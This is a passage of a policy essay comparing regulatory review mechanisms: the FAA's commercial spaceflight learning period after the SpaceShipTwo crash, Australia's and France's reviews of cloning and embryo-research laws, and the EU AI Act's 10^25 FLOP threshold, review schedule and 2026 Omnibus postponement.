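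A carrier aircraft released SpaceShipTwo at about 46,400 feet, and the rocket fired. The copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it just after 0.8. At that speed, the forces on the tail were too strong for the devices holding the feather down. The feather swung up, and the vehicle broke apart about 13 seconds after its release. The copilot died. The badly injured pilot regained consciousness when his parachute opened.

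The crash met the condition in section 50905(c) because it killed a crew member on a flight under an FAA experimental permit, and investigators identified the design feature and operating practice involved. The Congressional Research Service calls it the only event to have done so. The FAA could have restricted the feather's design or the practice of unlocking it during the climb, but it was not required to do either.

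The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, did not ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for new regulations. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), an existing rule covered the danger. To protect the public, the FAA required permit applicants to analyse the hazards that human error could cause, but Scaled Composites assumed that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time.

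The FAA noticed the gap after granting the permit in 2012 and renewing it in 2013. In July 2013 it waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked it to, and it issued two more waivers in 2014. It reasoned that other precautions, such as simulator training and chase planes, would prevent such errors from doing harm. But it did not establish that these precautions would protect against a single catastrophic mistake, and its inspectors did not check whether Scaled was following them.

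Both sides of the argument can use this evidence. Companies can say that the FAA had a suitable rule and set it aside, so another rule would not have saved the copilot. Critics can point to why oversight was poor. FAA engineers told investigators that managers had "filtered" or "scrubbed" any question to Scaled that did not directly concern public safety, and one evaluator described political pressure to issue permits. The NTSB found that managers seemed more concerned with staying within the agency's authority and meeting a 120-day deadline than with using their own experts.

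The NTSB did not blame the learning period for this. But the same fault could kill a pilot or drop wreckage on a town, and an agency that may regulate to protect the town but not the pilot will find that limit hard to apply. The NTSB concluded that the lack of a clear line between public safety and mission success had interfered with the FAA's review. The learning period probably made managers more cautious about asking questions that the law still allowed.

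It recommended that FAA staff deal directly with applicants, and that inspectors follow one company over time instead of being assigned to single launches. It also asked for guidance on human error. The FAA could do all of this without new regulatory powers.

### A trigger that permits and a trigger that requires

When its condition is met, a permissive trigger gives an official a power, while a mandatory trigger changes the law or obliges the official to act. The two can look alike in a bill, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the condition is met and the official does nothing. The 2004 act contained both kinds, as the bill text in SpaceRef's *House Floor Debate on Commercial Space Launch Act of 2004* (2004) shows.

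| Provision | Condition | If the FAA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules after an accident | A death, serious injury or dangerous near miss aboard | No new rule |
| Suspension of a licence | A death or serious injury, and a finding that more are likely | The company keeps its licence |
| Bar on new licences and permits | Three years pass without the final regulations the act ordered | No company can get a new licence or permit to fly people |

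Under the last provision, everyone lost something if the FAA delayed. Companies that wanted to fly had a reason to press the agency to finish its regulations on permits, crews and informed consent, and it wrote them. After the SpaceShipTwo crash, nobody with much influence lost anything if the FAA did not act. The law also directs the agency to promote the industry it regulates, which did little to encourage it to use an optional power. The FAA could not have used the act's special power of suspension either, because that power does not apply to permits.

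The FAA had defensible reasons not to write a rule. Spacecraft systems differ, so a rule about the feather would have applied to only one design, whose makers already had strong reasons to fix it. A more useful rule might have required every company to design its vehicle so that a single mistake could not destroy it. But section 50905(c) allowed the FAA only to restrict or prohibit what had already caused harm, so such a general duty would have been open to challenge.

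The rule also would not have covered test flights. An accident on a test flown under a permit can meet the condition, but the resulting rules apply only to launches that carry someone "for compensation or hire", which a permit forbids. So the copilot's death could have led to better protection for Virgin Galactic's customers, but not for the next test crew.

A mandatory trigger could have forced the FAA to write a safety rule that was hasty or aimed at the wrong problem. The Glenn amendment was similarly rigid, forcing sanctions on India and Pakistan and giving the President no way to lift them. Congress could have set a weaker requirement, such as having the FAA decide within a year of a fatal accident whether to make a rule, and publish its reasons. This would be a small burden for an agency with good reasons to wait. Under current law, the FAA does not have to explain why it has not used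 the power.

### What Congress did with the lesson

The NTSB adopted its report in July 2015. That November, 13 months after the crash, Congress extended the learning period by seven and a half years, the longest of the eight extensions.

Congress also added review clauses. The FAA had to report every 30 months on the industry's progress with voluntary standards, propose ways to measure readiness for regulation, and suggest a transition plan. An outside body had to assess by the end of 2022 whether industry and government were ready. Congress also made clear that the FAA could discuss possible rules with companies before the period ended.

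The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the outside assessment for the FAA. In its April 2023 report, RAND recommended letting the learning period expire. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". Congress has extended the period five times since RAND's report. The end date never depended on the reviews' findings, and the December 2024 extension required no further reports.

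### Whether anyone learned

The companies say the period has worked. The spaceflight operators on the FAA's advisory committee, which include every American company that flies people, all agreed that it was "crucial to supporting a robust and safe" industry. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the industry at an immature stage and slow the development of safer technology. Others doubted that the FAA had the staff to regulate the industry. The National Space Society, which promotes space travel, backed the May 2024 extension as protection against "premature and uninformed regulation".

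The safety record gives them some support. By May 2025 no passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight, and no orbital flight had failed catastrophically. But SpaceX has flown many of its orbital missions for NASA, which sets its own safety standards for companies that carry its astronauts. The record therefore provides little evidence of how companies behave without a regulator.

One of 36 suborbital flights, or 2.8 percent, had ended in catastrophic failure. NASA requires its crewed missions to be designed so that the estimated risk of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Even a vehicle that just met that limit would have about a one in eight chance of at least one such failure in 36 flights, so 36 flights are too few to tell whether the suborbital companies do better or worse than NASA's limit.

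The critics' best evidence is how little safety knowledge the industry shared. Companies no doubt learned a great deal about their own vehicles, but a regulator needs lessons that apply across the industry. RAND did not find that the moratorium had itself helped produce voluntary standards, measures of progress or readiness for regulation. Even the industry's advisory committee called the use of published safety standards "minimal". The FAA started a database of lessons from accidents and near misses in 2010, but five years later it held only three entries, all from August 2010. Companies fear giving away secrets to competitors, and the law does not protect the safety data they volunteer as it protects data from airlines.

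Companies want to agree on standards before the FAA writes rules. The FAA replies that they may have agreed on so few partly because there are no rules. I find the FAA more convincing, because companies had almost 20 years without rules in which to produce standards. The small number of flights excuses much of the delay in the first decade, but less of the delay since 2021.

Congress has no agreed way to tell when the learning is complete. The FAA proposed indicators such as the industry's size, its safety and the state of voluntary reporting, but acknowledged that they had no "specific and measurable metrics", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The agency said it had left the indicators open to give Congress the most flexibility. This also lets a legislator cite the same indicators at every deadline to argue that the industry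 is not ready.

### The date in 2028

In May 2026 the end date in the U.S. Code was still 1 January 2028. Government policy that year focused on increasing the number of launches. A presidential policy of 20 August projects more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026). In November the FAA proposed three rules on when a rocket must abort its flight and on the danger from vehicles breaking up on re-entry, as AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports. A broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027, and the law firm alert *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) says its purpose is to increase launch capacity.

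If Congress lets the learning period end, the FAA will be allowed to propose passenger safety rules, but none will take effect immediately. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from the first meetings of its advisory group to a final rule, which would have meant 2028 if Congress had not intervened. Some of that work is done, but a final rule before 2030 would still be quick. Congress may also move the date again, since bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 would have extended the period to 2029 or later. A company designing a spacecraft in 2026 could not rule out federal safety rules during the vehicle's working life, but given the record since 2012, it would be rash to expect them on the date in the statute.

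## Compulsory reviews of cloning and embryo research laws

In 2002 Australia's Parliament ordered a review of its new laws on cloning and embryo research. Within a year of receiving the report, it adopted the main proposal, although the prime minister and the leader of the opposition both opposed it. The US Congress, by contrast, extended the spaceflight learning period five times after an outside assessment had recommended letting it expire. France also promised to re-examine its bioethics laws by three set dates, and it missed all of them.

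### What Australia banned and what it licensed

The Australian laws followed an agreement in April 2002 between the prime minister and the heads of the state and territory governments. The Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to create a cloned human embryo or place one in a body. The usual cloning method is somatic cell nuclear transfer, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. In reproductive cloning, the resulting embryo is used to produce a child, who would be a genetic copy of the person who supplied the cell. Researchers were more interested in keeping the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and taking stem cells from it, but the act banned that too.

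The second law, Australia's *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002*, let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment if they had a licence from a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council. At first they could use only embryos created before 5 April 2002, because of fears that clinics would produce extra embryos for research. A sunset clause ended this restriction on 5 April 2005, which gave officials three years to set up licensing and inspections. Two months later, the minister appointed people to review the law. They found no evidence that clinics were overproducing embryos and saw no need to restore the restriction.

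The unusually detailed review clause required the minister to commission an independent review, by people every state accepted, as soon as possible after the acts' second anniversary. The reviewers had to consult widely, consider new science and community standards, and recommend amendments. Their written report was due before the third anniversary, 19 December 2005, and had to go to both houses of Parliament and to the Council of Australian Governments, where national and state leaders met.

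### The Lockhart review

The minister for ageing, Julie Bishop, was slow to start the review. Trudinger (2005) reported in *The hard cell* that scientists were still waiting in April 2005 to hear who would carry it out and what it would cover. Bishop appointed six people in June, which left them about six months to finish.

John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, chaired the committee. *The Lockhart Review Recommendations*, from the Parliament of Australia, profiles the members. Loane Skene was a law professor and ethicist, Ian Kerridge a clinical ethicist and blood specialist, Pamela McCombe a neurologist and Peter Schofield a neuroscientist. Barry Marshall, a microbiologist, shared that year's Nobel Prize in medicine.

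The Legislation Review Committee (2005) received more than a thousand written submissions and visited every state and territory except Tasmania, where it held a video conference. It also used opinion surveys, visits to research sites and a commissioned survey of the science published since 2001. More than 100 people addressed the committee in person, according to Beran's *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* (2005).

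Australians disagreed deeply about the moral status of an embryo, and the committee did not expect to change that. It argued that the greater an activity's likely benefit, the stronger and more widely shared a moral objection must be to justify a criminal ban. Reproductive cloning easily met this standard for a ban, since almost everyone opposed it and cloned animals had serious health problems. Opinion on cloning embryos for research was divided and the medical benefits might be large, so the committee recommended allowing it under licence. People who believe that an embryo is a human being could fairly object that this reasoning was weighted against them, because their case for a ban weakened as more people disagreed with them.

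The report made 54 recommendations, and all six members agreed to it. It recommended keeping the bans on placing a cloned embryo in a woman's body and on growing any embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Some of the other recommendations were meant to correct mistakes in the law that had shown up only in practice. The 2002 act treated a fertilised egg as an embryo once two pronuclei, the separate packets of genetic material from the egg and the sperm, had appeared. Parliament had, apparently unintentionally, stopped research on maturing eggs in the laboratory, a technique that might spare women some hormone treatment. The committee proposed treating the egg as an embryo only from the first cell division, about a day into development.

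Lockhart delivered the report on 19 December 2005. Read strictly, the act required it a day earlier, but nobody seems to have minded.

### The free votes of 2006

The parties allowed a free vote on the bill that followed. Prime Minister John Howard and the Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, argued that the sanctity of human life should come before possible cures, but the House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 December 2006, as Echo Education recounts. The majorities in both houses were small, according to They Vote For You, a website that tracks Australian votes.

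The Parliament of Australia's amending act (2006) divided the offences into practices that are "completely prohibited", such as placing a cloned embryo in a body, and practices that are "prohibited unless authorised by a licence". It moved the creation of cloned embryos into the second group and raised the maximum penalty for several of the complete prohibitions from 10 to 15 years in prison.

Parliament did not accept all of the committee's proposals. The committee had wanted to let scientists put human nuclei into animal eggs, which would have reduced the need for women to donate eggs, but the new act provided no licence for this. The committee had also proposed letting the licensing body approve research that fell outside the law's literal wording but within its "tenor", so that officials could keep up with the science between reviews. The act left this out, so Parliament would still have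 to vote on any change to what a licence could cover.

### A second review that changed little

The 2006 act required another review, with a report due before 12 December 2010. Mark Butler, by then the minister, appointed the reviewers on 21 December 2010, nine days after that deadline. They finished in May 2011.

Peter Heerey, another former federal judge, chaired this committee. Skene served again, alongside the immunologist Ian Frazer, the midwife and educator Faye Thompson, and Kevin McGovern, a Catholic priest who ran a health ethics centre. They received 264 submissions, down from 1,035 in 2005. The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011) made 33 recommendations, most of them technical, and advised keeping the basic structure of the law. This time the members disagreed about research cloning, so the 2005 consensus may have depended partly on who was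 on the committee.

Research cloning had become harder to defend because it had made little progress and because, in 2007, scientists had learned to turn adult cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using an embryo. Opponents said this removed any justification for creating embryos in order to destroy them. Supporters replied that nobody had yet shown the new cells to be equivalent. The majority kept the law as it was, but noted that the licensing body already had to consider whether researchers could reasonably achieve the same advance by other means. As the alternatives improved, scientists would find it harder to get a licence for cloning, even if Parliament did not change the law.

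The committee also recommended a review every five years. Parliament had not acted on this by October 2016, when the *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* (Parliament of Australia, 2016) still provided only for the reviews ordered in 2002 and 2006.

### France's late revisions

France passed its first bioethics laws in 1994 and promised to revise the main one within five years. The 2004 law again gave Parliament five years to re-examine the whole law. The 2011 law set the next revision for 2018.

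| Law | Next revision due | Next law passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | July 1999 | August 2004 | 5 years |
| August 2004 | August 2009 | 2011 | About 2 years |
| 2011 | 2018 | August 2021 | About 3 years |

The table makes France look slightly worse than it should, since a parliament starts examining a law well before it passes a new one. But in September 2019 a committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, was still examining the bill that became the 2021 law. After the bill left the committee, the full Assembly adopted Romeiro Dias's *Amendement n° 2307* (2019), which would have shortened the next review interval from seven years to five.

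France's 1994 law banned embryo research, and its 2004 law kept the ban but allowed exceptions for a limited time. In 2011 Parliament made the exceptions permanent. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La voie de l'interdiction reste dominante* lists the conditions: a project had to be scientifically sound and ethical, be likely to lead to major medical progress, and have no alternative that avoided human embryos. By the 2021 revision, a system of authorization had replaced the ban. The committee text in Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique* (2021) still required proof of a project's scientific relevance, but allowed its purpose to be either medical or to improve knowledge of human biology.

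In 2011 the government tried to drop the periodic re-examination, but Parliament put a date back. In its answer to *Question écrite n° 96882*, from Joissains-Masini, a member of its own party, the government argued that a fixed date could come too late for some subjects and too early for others, because science can speed up suddenly while society may need time to accept a change. Catholic family associations, which feared unlimited research on embryos, had protested at losing the re-examination.

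A deadline for review does not stop a legislature from acting sooner, though the government was right that no fixed interval will match the pace of research. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une catharsis* points out that France changed its organ donation rules in 2017 without waiting for the next revision. It also notes that each revision has allowed more than the last. People who dislike that trend have reason to be wary of reviews, though they would lose a chance to object if the reviews ended.

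### Who has to do what by when

In France, the duty to review the law fell on Parliament as a whole. No particular person had to write anything, and the old law stayed in force if Parliament was late, so a government with other priorities could miss the deadline with few consequences. Preparations also grew longer, because the government consulted more institutions each time and, from the 2011 revision on, the public as well.

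In Australia, six named people had a legal duty to report by a certain day, and they met the deadline even though the minister had used up half their time. The minister could not easily appoint allies, because the states had to agree to the choice. The report went straight to Parliament and proposed specific amendments, so members who wanted change did not have to wait for the government to develop a policy. The free vote mattered at least as much, because under normal party discipline two leaders opposed to the bill could probably have stopped it.

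The second review exposed a weakness in the clause. The reviewers had a fixed reporting date, but the minister only had to start the review "as soon as possible", and until he appointed someone, nobody was responsible for meeting the deadline. Parliament had dealt with a similar delay in the same 2006 act, which required the minister to give both houses written reasons if a seat on the licensing body stayed empty for three months. A similar duty to explain a late review would have been little burden. The reviews in the EU AI Act also depend on an official body starting them on time.

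Even a well-designed review clause only brings the question before the legislature. Congress also received RAND's assessment of spaceflight rules, but the companies that followed the subject most closely wanted no change. In Australia, scientists and many patients' families wanted the law changed and had a bill to support.

### The part that did not move

The ban on reproductive cloning stayed in place through both Australian reviews, while Parliament changed much of the law around it. This seems to support dividing a law into a fixed part and a part that legislators expect to revise. The four practices in the table are a test of that idea.

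| Practice | 2002 law | 2006 law | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cloned embryo in a body | Up to 15 years in prison | Up to 15 years | Still banned in 2022 |
| Growing an embryo in a laboratory past 14 days | Up to 10 years | Up to 15 years | 2011 review recommended no change |
| Creating a cloned embryo | Up to 15 years | Allowed with a licence | 2011 review kept this by majority |
| Creating an embryo by fertilisation with DNA from more than two people | Up to 10 years | Up to 15 years | Licences for mitochondrial donation from 2022 |

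Even Australia's strictest prohibitions on cloning and embryo research did not always last. In 2002 Parliament made creating a cloned embryo punishable as severely as trying to bring one to birth, but four years later it let scientists apply for a licence to create them. In 2006 it listed embryos with DNA from more than two people among its complete prohibitions. In 2022 it created licences for mitochondrial donation, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, with a donor's (Parliament of Australia, 2022). The resulting embryo carries a little of the donor's DNA as well as the parents'.

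In October 2022, section 9 of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* still banned placing a cloned embryo in a body. The ban would probably have survived in any form, because it had hardly any opponents. None of the 264 submissions to the second review supported reproductive cloning. France's ban on embryo research had a similar standing as a principle in 1994, but researchers wanted it removed, and the French Parliament weakened it with exceptions before replacing it.

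The division may still have helped the bill pass in 2006. Members could vote for a single bill that allowed research cloning, kept the ban on reproductive cloning and increased the penalties for other practices. The majorities were so small that this reassurance could have decided the result, though the vote records cannot show whether it did. A clear division also lets outsiders see which rules the legislature expects to reopen.

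The Australian record suggests keeping the permanent core small and using it for outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as the birth of a cloned child. Definitions and measurements belong in the revisable part, because scientists may find within a few years that the lines were drawn in the wrong place, as they did with the two pronuclei. The figure of 10^27 operations in the invented AI licensing rule is one such measurement. A permanent core would be harder to write for AI, because companies want to train larger models and would push against a permanent limit on training from the day it took effect, whereas hardly anyone in Australia wanted to clone a child.

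## Thresholds, reviews and moving start dates in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a compute threshold like the one in the invented licensing rule, and a procedure for changing that threshold without a new law. It also requires a long series of reviews. But its first major change came through an ordinary amending law that postponed many of the Act's duties. That law took effect in July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin.

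### A presumption that a company can contest

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Because experts may disagree about such tests, the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). That is a hundredth of the limit in the invented rule. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros, and adds that only a handful of companies were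 developing models with systemic risk.

A company can calculate its training compute in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act expects developers to know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. The company has the figures itself, though outsiders often have to estimate them, whereas the American nuclear test ban depended on tests that a foreign government might hide.

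A developer whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under Article 51, the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The criteria in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* (Mishcon de Reya) include the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns.

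The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the company or the Commission has to make the case. If a model is above 10^25 FLOP, the company must persuade the Commission that it does not belong in the group. The strict rules usually won't apply to a model below the threshold unless the Commission acts.

### How the Commission can change the number

The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a rule that changes part of a law without the full legislative process. Under Article 51, it "shall" do this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 sets out the procedure, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the latest version of that article.

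Suppose the Commission decides to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments meet, on 1 March 2027. Each has until 1 June to object, and either can extend the deadline to 1 September. The threshold stays the same by default until the Commission acts, but after the notification the new figure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time.

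The power to make these changes lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the power nine months before it runs out. Either institution may also revoke the power at any time, though any delegated act already in force would remain. The Parliament or the Council can therefore end the power alone but must act to do so, whereas in the American surveillance cases one house of Congress could end a temporary power simply by not voting to renew it.

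The Commission has no deadline for reconsidering the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 and decides for itself when a change is necessary. The 2026 amending law did not change Article 51, and the text on the Commission's website still gives the same figure.

### What a fixed line catches and misses

Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might justify a new threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold and the Commission may want to raise it. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

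An example with round numbers shows both effects. Suppose that in 2024 a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to give a model some worrying capability, and better methods halve this requirement every year. One company starts with a training run of 10^24 FLOP and quadruples the amount each year. A second uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP every year. The table gives amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the Act's threshold is 10.

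| Year | Needed for the worrying capability | Growing company's run | Steady company's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2026 | 2.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 2027 | 1.25 | 64 | 2 |

The growing company crosses the threshold in 2026, and by 2027 it uses more than six times the threshold amount of computation. If ten other companies follow the same path, the Act's strictest rules will cover many developers instead of a few. The steady company stays far below the threshold, so the law presumes nothing about its model, even though by 2027 the company uses more computation than the worrying capability requires.

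These rates are assumptions, and the timing depends heavily on them. The steady company reaches the capability once the requirement has fallen to a fifth of its 2024 level, which takes about 2.3 halvings. That is roughly a year and a half if each halving takes eight months, and more than four and a half years if each takes two years. The growing company would cross the threshold after about 20 months if its runs quadruple in size each year, or about 40 months if they double.

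The direction of the two effects is much clearer than their speed, which is hard to measure because developers do not always publish their training compute and the result depends on which capability one tests. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model do more computation for each answer, which does not add to its training compute.

Whether the European Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission says the threshold should single out the most advanced models. On that view, a 2027 model that only matches what the best models could do a few years earlier matters little, and the threshold should rise as ordinary training runs get larger. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous because other models have become more capable. Someone worried about that danger would want the threshold to fall.

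Neither change works well alone. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would free the growing company from the presumption in both 2026 and 2027, although its models are far more capable than those that worried legislators in 2024. The Commission would then have to rely more on designating individual models, which requires someone to notice them first. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the steady company, but also any company that used as much computation with older methods and got a weaker model. Capability tests, which AI companies use in their own safety frameworks, address the danger more directly. Compute thresholds in American state laws have the same problem as the EU's.

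### A calendar of reviews

Article 112 sets the dates for reviewing the Act. The duties in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, change the transparency rules or improve supervision; progress on standards for energy-efficient models |
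| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| 2 August 2028, once | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| 2 August 2031, once | Enforcement |

None of these duties refers to the compute threshold, so its first scheduled examination is the general review of 2029, five years after the Act came into force. If the assumptions in the example held until then, the growing company would be training with about 10^27 FLOP, and the worrying capability would need only about 3 × 10^23. The Commission can act sooner, and says it monitors developments continuously. But the Act could easily have set a date for reconsidering the threshold, which is one of theParts most likely to become outdated.

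The Commission also reviews a law that it helps to enforce, whereas six independent reviewers, whom every state had to accept, reviewed Australia's cloning laws. But Article 112 requires the Commission to take account of the findings of the Parliament, the Council and other bodies, and the Commission must propose any amendments it concludes are necessary.

### The first yearly review

The Commission sent its first yearly review to the Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026. By then much of the evidence was a year old. Officials had consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and studied incidents reported up to the end of May 2025. The next review was due later in 2026.

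Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They said it was too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. One government suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the danger, but promised to keep monitoring it.

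The incident data were more useful because they revealed a gap in the Act's bans. A database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission found that almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other laws. It looked more closely at about 30 percent and found that the Act banned certain systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour, but not systems that produce sexual deepfakes of real people or child abuse material. The ban on manipulation did not cover these systems because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

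Legislators closed that gap seven weeks after the report, when the amending law of 8 July 2026 banned such systems from 2 December. That is very little time for EU legislation, so the negotiators had probably heard the idea before the report reached them. It also helped that they already had a bill to amend the Act, much as Congress changed the rules on national security letters in 2006 because it was already renewing other powers. The review supplied evidence, but without that bill the Commission would have had to propose a new one, since it cannot add to the list of bans by delegated act.

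### A start date tied to standards

The Commission proposed that bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that screens job applications or identifies faces for the police. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Under the original Act, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in products from 2 August 2027.

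Companies were supposed to be able to follow technical standards that show in detail how to meet the law's general requirements. European standards bodies were late in writing them, and many governments were late in setting up supervisory authorities. The Commission proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

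If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 September 2026, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 1 March 2027, six months later. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the backstop date would have arrived before the six months were over. The condition could therefore make the duties start earlier than December 2027, but not later.

The Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the backstop dates. Under the enacted law, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products, 12 months later than planned.

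The law's explanation gives no reason for replacing the condition with fixed dates. It attributes the delay to missing standards and authorities, and to the extra cost that would result, and asks the Commission to have its support ready in time "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". The compliance vendor Klarvo reports that two committees of the Parliament rejected the conditional approach, but does not say why.

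Certainty was probably an important reason for preferring a fixed date. A hospital supplier or software company that needs a year to redesign a product can plan for a date in 2027, but not for a decision that might come at any time and leave it six months to comply. The condition would also have put the Commission in the awkward position of judging its own progress as well as that of the standards bodies, because it had not yet issued some of the guidance whose absence was delaying the rules.

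The legislators were also short of time, and two fixed dates were easier to agree on quickly than a definition of when standards are good enough. The Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that they gave priority to the new timetable because the August 2026 date was so close. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they signed the law on 8 July, the EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. If the talks had failed, the original duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 2 August.

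Companies lost nothing from this change because they got the latest date the Commission had offered and could now rely on it. But it removed the chance of an earlier start for job applicants and others the rules protect, though that chance may have been small given the state of the standards.

The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. As the Future of Life Institute's text shows, a company that has sold even one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment tool first sold in October 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August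 2030 even if they do not change. For all other systems, the exemption works like a generous savings clause, and each postponement allows more of them to qualify.

The legislators could also postpone the duties again, but only by passing another law. Otherwise the duties will begin on the date now in the Act. The American spaceflight date would also have applied without a new law, and Congress has moved it eight times. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 gained less from the delay than those that waited, so companies now have less reason to prepare early for December 2027.

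### Schrepel's count

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argued in the month of the Commission's proposal that a pause would not solve the Act's main problem, which he saw as its rigidity. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, responded to the economist Mario Draghi, who had called for a pause. Schrepel shared Draghi's concern that the EU was moving too fast without grasping the drawbacks of its rules, but thought the law would be just as rigid after a delay.

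His criticism rests on a comparison of eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, which he scored on fourteen criteria of adaptability. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) gives the main results:

| Feature | How many of the eight laws |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect data on the law's effects | About six |
| Reporting in a form that computers can process | Two |
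| Defined indicators of how the law is performing | Two, including the AI Act |
| Real-time monitoring | One, for very large online platforms |
| Someone other than the Commission can start a revision | None |

He concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". Officials gather information and write reports, but no one has to change the rules in response. He would like laws to require a revision once a measurable limit is passed, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of cost for small companies. He would also let national authorities and technical bodies start a review.

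The history of the AI Act supports part of his case. The early drafts sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a separate set of rules for models that could serve almost any purpose. They could do so because they had not yet passed the Act. Once it had passed, a delegated act could have changed the compute threshold but not created the rules around it.

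The AI Act can adapt more than Schrepel suggests. Under Article 112, the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose amendments when technology or risks change, whereas Schrepel writes that it "may". The difference is small, because the Commission still decides what is necessary. The Commission can also remove uses from the Act's high-risk list, not only add them as Schrepel says. Article 7 allows removal if a use no longer poses a high risk and the change would not reduce overall protection.

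People who must obey a law need to know what it will require. For eight months after November 2025, makers of stand-alone high-risk systems could not be sure whether their duties would begin in August 2026. If the EU revised its rules whenever an indicator crossed some limit, companies might face this uncertainty much more often, and large firms with big legal departments would cope best.

Schrepel can answer that a limit published in advance is more predictable than the Commission's judgement, but that depends on the quality of the indicator. The Commission's first review had data on 3,791 incidents, but almost half were irrelevant to the Act or already covered by other laws, and many of the summaries were too short to classify. A rule that reopened the law after 3,000 incidents, for example, would have reacted largely to events the Act was never meant to prevent. Compliance costs are easier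 to count, but companies would supply the figures and have a reason to inflate them. Such numbers are a weak basis for changing a rule automatically, though they could sensibly be used to require the Commission to examine the rule and publish its reasons for keeping it.

Full legislation can also be quicker than Schrepel's phrase "taking years" suggests. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months. But it mostly postponed costs for companies, and an approaching deadline put pressure on both institutions to agree. A bill to lower the compute threshold would impose new duties on developers, and the Act contains no deadline that would speed its passage.

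## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

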